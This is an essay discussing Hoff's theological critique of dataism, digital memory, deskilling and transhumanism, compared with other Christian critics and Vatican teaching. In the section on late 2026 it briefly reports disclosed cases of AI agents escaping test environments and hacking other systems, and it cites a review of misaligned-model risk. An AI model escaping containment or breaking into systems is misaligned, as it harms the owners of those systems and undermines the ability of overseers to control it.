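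Hoff thinks lived intelligence needs mechanical routine. A mathematician who has forgotten why a theorem holds may write out the familiar steps until the insight returns. Hoff draws on Husserl and Derrida to argue that living thought depends on dead repetition, and that the trouble starts when people confuse the two. Leibniz, who built a calculating machine in the 1670s, hoped for a formal language that would let people prove everything without the labour of thinking. In Hoff's view, dataists mistake mechanical routine for insight.

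Memory is Hoff's other main example. Augustine taught in *On the Trinity* that memory, understanding and will are one mind and one life. We remember that we understand and want things, we understand that we remember, and we can want to remember. So a memory always belongs to someone who is interpreting it and who wants something now. In the *Confessions*, Augustine recalls stealing pears at sixteen. As a bishop, he sees in the same theft what he couldn't see as a boy. His account of time in that book allows for this, because the past exists for us as present memory and the future as present expectation.

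Hoff sets this against Google's "world memory". One chapter title in the 2021 book describes autocompletion as a neo-puritan attack on "the eros of forgetting", and another links forgiveness to the unity of remembering and forgetting. A search record preserves what someone did without what they have since understood. Hoff expresses the resulting judgment with a phrase from the Upanishads, *tat tvam asi*, which he reads as a merciless "this is what you are".

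A Spanish case shows what he has in mind. In 1998 a newspaper announced the auction of Mario Costeja González's property to recover social security debts. More than a decade later, a search for his name still brought up the notice. In 2014 the European Court of Justice ruled that people in his position can require Google to remove such links from searches for their names. The newspaper could keep its page. The ruling supports Hoff's worry, but also shows that a court can address it without adopting Augustine's theory of the mind. Forgetting can also do harm, since people abused in church institutions have often needed old files to prove what those institutions preferred to forget.

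### Leviathan 4.0 and the loss of knowledge

Hoff bases his answer to Kurzweil on this view of intelligence. In the preface to the 2021 book, he says the danger is that human intelligence gradually adapts to "the data-based decision procedures of anonymous machines" (my translation of *datenbasierten Entscheidungsverfahren anonymer Maschinen*), not that an artificial superintelligence displaces it. He blames the belief that engineers, investors and managers can find an exact solution to every problem, rather than digital technology as such.

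Hoff calls the political form of this adaptation the "Leviathan 4.0", an internet ruled by code. Hobbes's subjects could read and argue about the laws that constrained them. Amazon and Netflix predict what users want before they have thought about it, so the companies have little need for their considered consent. Hoff describes a vicious circle in which institutions measure people more as they trust them less, and constant measurement makes people lose confidence in common affairs. His example is hospitals, where nurses once had time to talk with patients and relatives, but managers now work with performance indicators that don't measure care or gratitude.

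The result is symbolic misery, and Stiegler's name for the process that leads there is proletarianisation. Marx had described how craftsmen lost their know-how to machines, and Stiegler extended the idea to every kind of knowledge:

- Industrial workers lost the knowledge of how to make things.
- In the twentieth century, consumers lost the knowledge of how to live (*savoir-vivre*) to the culture industry.
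- In the age of big data, political, economic and cultural leaders are losing the ability to judge, because they trust the calculations more than themselves.

Stiegler liked to cite Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, who told Congress in October 2008 that he had found a flaw in his model of how the world works. In Stiegler's view, even Greenspan no longer understood the financial system he had overseen.

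Hoff is too quick to assume that educated judgement was better than the procedures that replaced it. He mocks anonymous marking and peer review, but universities adopted them partly because educated judges tend to favour people they know. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) compared experts with formulas in 136 studies, on questions such as diagnoses and relapse into crime. The formulas were about ten per cent more accurate on average, and experts did clearly better in only a small minority of studies. Hoff calls the belief that mechanical procedures beat intuition a faith, but for many predictions it is well supported. His complaint still holds for questions this evidence doesn't settle, such as what is worth predicting in a hospital or what a nurse should say to a frightened patient.

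### The red herring in late 2026

Hoff called transhumanism a red herring before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Mathematical results from AI have since made that charge harder to defend. Scott Aaronson's "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) reports that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem concerning which approximate solutions computers can find efficiently. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on it for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. Later that month, OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, in "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding" (October 2026).

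Both proofs have a version in Lean, a program that checks every step by fixed rules. They show that a machine can find a new idea in a field where, on Hoff's account, eros leads the search. They don't show that a machine feels drawn to an idea, because a theorem that passes Lean's check is true whether or not anything understood it. Lived intelligence may still be what makes mathematics worth doing, but it is no longer the only way to reach an important result.

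Other work supports Hoff's view better. In "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research. None met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task, and the models had trouble picking out the key findings. That trouble matches Hoff's claim that calculators lack a sense of what matters, but it doesn't show whether they will continue to lack it.

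An AI can be dangerous whether or not it has lived intelligence. In December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases of AI agents that got out of test environments and hacked other systems. An agent can do such damage without longing for freedom if it is good at breaking into computers and its way of carrying out a task leads it to do so. Hoff himself compares chatbots to the farmer's statue of the Virgin, which moves people without intending anything, and a machine that can influence people in this way can also harm them.

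None of this amounts to a superintelligence. In its review of Anthropic's risk report, METR (October 2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. But it attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, more than to safeguards or training, and capabilities are growing. Hoff was right to distrust the myth of a supercomputer that arrives like a god, but wrong to treat the power of machines as a distraction.

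### What happened to the endoscopists

The other half of his answer, that people adapt their judgement to machines, is harder to test, but one study comes close. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. To see how well doctors did without the system once they had got used to it, the researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

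The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before and 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. The drop of six percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Each of the nineteen doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Something other than AI could have caused the drop, because the study had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI. The centres also became much busier, with colonoscopies rising from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI, and hurried doctors miss more. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill. Perhaps the doctors had only stopped concentrating when no box appeared on the screen, and would have recovered after a few weeks without AI.

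If AI was the cause, the study supports Stiegler's account of lost know-how better than Hoff's broader thesis. The doctors seem to have looked less carefully because they had got used to a machine's help. They didn't begin to think like machines, and we can infer little from their case about politicians or managers. But the study does connect the two dangers that Hoff wants to keep apart. Doctors who can no longer find an adenoma on their own will have trouble noticing when the system misses one, as will programmers supervising an agent whose code they can no longer read. This lost skill will matter more as the machines become more capable.

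## What does Hoff propose, and how do other Christian critics differ?

Hoff wants people to recover a sense of the holy. In the preface to the 2021 book, he says that humans differ from probabilistic calculating machines because something holy can move them to change, and that they mature into full persons through such changes. He adds that the holy is objectively present, so he doesn't see it as a feeling that believers project onto the world.

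### The holy and the discernment of spirits

Hoff takes much of this from the philosopher Max Scheler (1874–1928), who held that people perceive values through feeling before they argue about them. Scheler ranked these values in ascending order: what pleases the senses, health and vitality, the goods of the mind, and the holy. People who lower their voices beside a deathbed, for example, usually haven't decided to do so but are responding to something that seems to demand it. Hoff thinks theologians should start from such responses. In the last chapter of the book, he argues that we have to ask about the holy to understand the word "human", not the other way round.

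An obvious difficulty is that people have also felt awe before flags and dictators. Hoff distinguishes an objective order of values from the rules by which each culture prefers some values to others. This distinction could explain why people disagree, but it doesn't settle who is right. He therefore needs a way to test what moves people, and he finds it in the discernment of spirits, which he discusses at the end of the first part of the book.

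In the classic story, Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, was recovering from a battle wound in 1521. He daydreamed sometimes about the deeds he would do for a noble lady and sometimes about imitating the saints. He enjoyed both, but the thoughts of the lady left him dry and discontented, while the thoughts of the saints left him cheerful. He concluded that he had to judge an impulse by where it led him as well as by how it felt. Someone could examine an evening spent on a phone in the same way.

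Discernment takes practice, so Hoff turns to what Foucault called technologies of the self, the exercises through which people work on their own character. The Stoic Seneca reviewed his day every night, and Christians developed similar habits of confession and prayer. Hoff counts these exercises as prostheses too, in his wide sense of the word. He wants people to use these old techniques to gain more freedom in dealing with new technologies, rather than give up technology for spirituality.

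### When a technology enlivens people and when it drains them

Hoff and Dürr (2025) apply discernment directly to technology in *Umrisse einer trinitarischen Technikanthropologie* ("Outlines of a trinitarian anthropology of technology"). Oliver Dürr is a Swiss theologian whose doctoral jury included Hoff. The two start from Augustine's unity of memory, understanding and will. They argue that a technology enlivens people when it helps them connect their memories and longings in a present understanding of their lives. It drains them when it takes over their remembering, because people's desire stirs when they make something new of the past.

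Their best example is a photo album. Someone who carefully assembles one has to choose pictures that do justice to the high and low points of a life, and the album can later help that person see the life as a whole. An algorithm selects by other criteria. People who believe a device can keep everything for them may lose track of what mattered.

To explain how this happens, Hoff and Dürr use Stiegler's extension of Husserl's theory of time:

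- A listener hears a melody, and not just single notes, because the notes that have just faded are still present to her in the current one. Husserl called this primary retention.
- The next day she can recall the melody, which is secondary retention.
- A score or a recording preserves it outside anyone's mind. Stiegler called this tertiary retention.

Recordings often support living memory, as when an old song brings back a forgotten summer. But Hoff and Dürr warn that digital records can also overwrite it, because events that no device brings up stay forgotten.

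They offer no study to support this, though some evidence exists. The psychologist Linda Henkel found in 2014 that museum visitors remembered fewer of the objects they had photographed than of those they had only looked at. The disadvantage disappeared when they zoomed in on a detail. Both results fit the argument, since the camera's effect on memory depended on how people used it.

Hoff and his co-author Dürr disagree with Stiegler about hope. Stiegler bases his theory on a Greek myth in which Epimetheus forgets to give human beings any abilities and Prometheus steals fire to make up for it. The gods take revenge with Pandora's box, which releases every plague and keeps hope inside. For Stiegler, technology is therefore always both remedy and poison, and nobody can know which will prevail. Hoff and Dürr respond with Genesis, where Adam and Eve tend the garden and name the animals before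 the Fall. They conclude that technology has a good original purpose and that its destructive effects, however serious, are not part of its nature.

This gives them a second and stricter test. An artefact is sacramental if it directs people's desire towards its fulfilment in God, and idolatrous if it encourages rivalry, deafness to others and self-worship. The test is hard to apply, because a dishwasher seems to be neither and the same phone can be used for prayer and also provoke envy. Hoff and Dürr partly allow for this by saying that a technology's effect depends on the cultural and spiritual practices around it, but that means they are judging a way of life more than an object.

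An atheist could use the test of enlivening and draining but not the sacramental one. The article argues that nobody judges technology from a neutral standpoint, but it doesn't claim that only Christians can judge it well. It mentions Foucault's Stoic-inspired care of the self as another approach.

### What this asks of designers

If tools shape desire, the people who design them share responsibility for the result. Hoff and Dürr say that memory technologies can help people become themselves or prevent it, depending on the design. They point to value-based engineering, which builds values into a system from the start and is the subject of a 2023 book by Spiekermann. They add no requirements of their own.

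A designer could derive some rules from the photo album. A photo service built on that model would let its owner choose the pictures and make deleting as easy as storing. It wouldn't show her a picture of her former husband unless she asked for it. But some widows may be glad when the service shows them a picture of their late husband, while others may find it unbearable. The designer would have to ask them, because she can't infer their reactions from the doctrine of the Trinity. She may also work for a company that earns more the longer people look at their screens. The article criticises that business model but doesn't say what an employee or a regulator should do about it.

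### Is Hoff too pessimistic?

Mark Coeckelbergh, who signed the 2017 manifesto with Hoff, admires the 2021 book and agrees that talk of superintelligence distracts from more urgent problems. But he wonders whether Hoff is too pessimistic about digital tools in spiritual life, since people could perhaps use AI for healing and liberation once they have freed it from transhumanist ideology. He also asks whether Hoff, who attacks dualism throughout the book, has kept one of his own between human beings and technology.

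The 2025 article doesn't mention Coeckelbergh, but it answers much of the charge of dualism. Hoff and Dürr argue that nobody can cleanly separate a person's inner life from outward techniques, because even the wish to say something arises within a language that the speaker didn't invent. They still contrast living intelligence with mindless machinery, but this is a distinction rather than a dualism, just as a violinist differs from her violin but can't play without it.

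The article only partly answers the charge of pessimism. It is hopeful in principle, claiming that people and technology together can bring about things nobody had thought possible. But most of its positive examples are old: the album, the diary, a mathematician scribbling on paper, and the spoon-carver whom Cusa used as a model of the creative mind. It also mentions digital sound recordings and bionic limbs favorably, but almost all its warnings are about digital media.

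A phone that reads the psalms to a blind woman would surely pass Hoff's test, as would a video link that lets a housebound man join evening prayer. A chatbot that helps someone review her day, the way Seneca reviewed his, is harder to judge. It might ask better questions than she would ask herself when tired, or it might flatter her. Coeckelbergh has this kind of case in mind, and Hoff's article offers little help with it.

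The theologian Joachim Valentin, whom Hoff thanks in his preface for comments on drafts, was more troubled by the book's form. In 2022 he praised it for bringing neglected premodern theology into present debates. But he thought Hoff kept leaving clear lines of argument for long digressions into the history of ideas, and that about 150 pages could have been moved into journal articles. He had also hoped to read more about the spiritual guides Hoff says people need. The criticism is fair, and the 2025 article addresses only part of it. The article is much shorter, but most of it is about Augustine and Stiegler, and it ends by saying that the project has only just begun.

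### Where other Christian critics find the error

Other Christian critics agree with Hoff that transhumanists promise a false salvation, but they differ from him on what the mistake is. The American Lutheran Ted Peters calls transhumanism a disguised religion in *The Ebullient Transhumanist and the Sober Theologian* (2019). Dürr's doctoral thesis, *Homo Novus* (2021), describes it as an attempt at self-redemption that competes with Christian hope. Bentz's *Homo Deus as Utopian Myth* (2025) concentrates on Harari and presents him as the prophet of a secular end-time.

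| | Where the error lies | Enhancement | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoff | The humanist picture of an autonomous person who merely uses tools | No general ban; depends on how it changes people's lives | Transformation by the holy |
| Peters | Trust in intelligence and neglect of sin | Acceptable as a means to Christian ends | Grace and resurrection |
| Dürr | The attempt to save oneself by technology | Wrong if it aims to leave humanity behind | Finite life that God perfects |
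| Bentz | Salvation turned into a goal within history | Modest gains possible, but no transcendence | A fulfilment to which people are called |

Peters compares transhumanists with the Gnostics, religious groups of the first Christian centuries who taught that a divine spark lies trapped in human beings and that secret knowledge sets it free. He says transhumanists replace the spark with intelligence and the redeemer with the singularity. Christians answered the Gnostics that people do evil even when they know better, because the fault is in their will. A more intelligent being could therefore be more dangerous. Peters thinks only love, which God's grace makes possible, can change people for the better.

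The comparison with Gnosticism fits mind uploading well, because many Gnostics also wanted to escape the body. It is a poor fit for the biologist Aubrey de Grey, who wants to repair ageing bodies so that people can go on living in them. The argument about the will is stronger and doesn't depend on the comparison. It also applies to AI companies that expect great benefits from more intelligent machines. However, greater intelligence can do good without greater goodwill, as when a cleverer doctor with ordinary goodwill cures more patients.

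Bentz relies on the political philosopher Eric Voegelin, who argued that modern movements try to bring about within history the fulfilment that Christians expect beyond it. He also draws on the historian of ideas Thomas Molnar, who pointed out that a utopian can blame every failure on the perfect state not having arrived yet. This describes some prophets of the singularity well, but it goes too far as a reading of Harari. Harari predicts that people will probably reach for bliss and immortality even if it kills them, and Bentz treats this prediction as advice.

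Calling transhumanism a religion or a myth doesn't refute it, least of all when the critic is religious. Dürr is more willing to ask why people find it attractive. He argues that transhumanists filled a gap left by theologians who had turned Christian hope into a private and otherworldly matter. He also thinks theologians have to answer the transhumanists' accusation that Christians neglect this life for the sake of the next.

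Hoff takes his critique further back than any of these critics do, to the modern humanism that transhumanists claim as their heritage. Bentz also criticizes liberal humanism, but Hoff objects more specifically that humanists misunderstood how people depend on their tools. He differs most sharply here from Peters (2024), who insists in *Christian Transhumanism and Transhumanist Christianity* that technology is "Only a tool" and that people set its purposes. Hoff and Dürr reject this view, which they illustrate with the gun lobby's slogan that people kill people and guns don't.

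Hoff explains smartphones and the wishes they create better than Peters does, but Peters better explains malice. Someone who uses an AI system to plan a murder may have wanted the victim dead long before he bought a computer, and no reform of design or culture would remove that possibility. Hoff believes in sin too, but he writes much more about how technologies misdirect desire than about people who knowingly choose evil.

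### Can Christians accept enhancement?

The philosopher and theologian Benedikt Göcke defended a moderate Christian transhumanism in 2017. According to the passages Peters quotes, Göcke thinks it morally valuable to increase people's physical and mental capacities, measured on an objective scale, provided they remain free and autonomous moral agents. He sees no theological reason against strengthening features that already belong to human nature, but he does not endorse replacing human beings with a new species. Peters largely agrees, though he thinks Göcke says too little about sin.

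Hoff expressly sets Göcke's position aside, probably because it relies on an objective scale of abilities and on the autonomous agent, and he distrusts both. If a pill doubled the number of events a person could recall, her memory would have improved on such a scale. But for Hoff and Dürr, remembering includes forgetting and reinterpreting, so the pill might make it harder for her to forgive her brother or to see her own past differently.

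That is a good objection to measuring a mind by its storage, but a weak reason to withhold the pill from someone with dementia, who would plainly be better off with it. Since Hoff judges each alteration by its effects, he can accept this use of the pill, and his practical conclusions may often be close to Göcke's. They would disagree mainly about what counts as an improvement.

Some Catholic teaching is stricter than either of them. *Communion and Stewardship*, a 2004 text of the International Theological Commission that Peters quotes, calls it "unthinkable" to produce a superhuman being through genetic modification. The commission treats a person's inherited biology as part of what makes that person unique, and objects to using it as raw material for improvements. This position is close to the bioconservatism that Hoff rejects. Bentz is more relaxed about modest improvements in thinking,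 strength or lifespan. He argues that people who had them would still be finite and wouldn't know what their lives were for.

### What should people hope for instead?

Transhumanists offer an answer to death, so their Christian critics need one too. Peters argues that a much longer life, or an uploaded one, would only prolong people's estrangement from God and from each other. He contrasts this with resurrection, in which God forgives and heals people as well as raising them. His argument shows why living for a very long time would not be salvation. He also calls the Christian view more realistic, and it may be more realistic about human wickedness, but neither point shows that resurrection will happen.

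Dürr combines the German words for "completion" and "finitude" into *Vollendlichkeit*, his term for a finite life that God brings to perfection. He follows Aquinas's principle that grace perfects nature and doesn't abolish it. On this view, the weak body people have now is already the seed of the risen one. Transhumanists such as Max More, by contrast, want progress without any final state, so every form of human life is only something to leave behind.

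Dürr's example of the problem is de Grey's "longevity escape velocity", the idea that medicine could add years to people's lives faster than they use them up. Someone who lived by this hope would be anxious, because they would depend on research never slowing down. But most people with a fatal illness would accept that anxiety if they could live longer.

Hoff says less about the dead than Peters or Dürr. In his 2025 article, he describes the vision of God as the goal of human desire, for which people prepare now through worship, memory and shared work. This fits his conviction that spirituality has to change how people live. But Peters and Dürr each give a fuller answer to a transhumanist who asks what Christians can offer a dying child.

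*Antiqua et nova*, a January 2025 note on artificial and human intelligence from two Vatican departments, describes human intelligence much as Hoff does, as embodied, relational and capable of insight as well as calculation. It also warns that people who make an idol of AI are really worshipping themselves. Unlike Hoff, it sets out concrete rules, taking medicine, education, work, war and other fields one at a time. For example, developers and users must not pass off an AI as a person, and decisions about a patient's treatment must stay with human beings.

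Pope Leo XIV has since moved closer to Hoff's interest in design. In a November 2025 message, he told AI developers that every design choice expresses a view of humanity and asked them to make moral discernment part of their work.

A rule such as the one about patients is easier to teach and enforce than anything Hoff proposes, but a doctor can obey it by signing whatever the system recommends. If she has stopped looking carefully for herself, as the Polish endoscopists may have, she makes the decision only formally. A hospital that wants doctors to decide must therefore also give them regular practice in deciding without the system.
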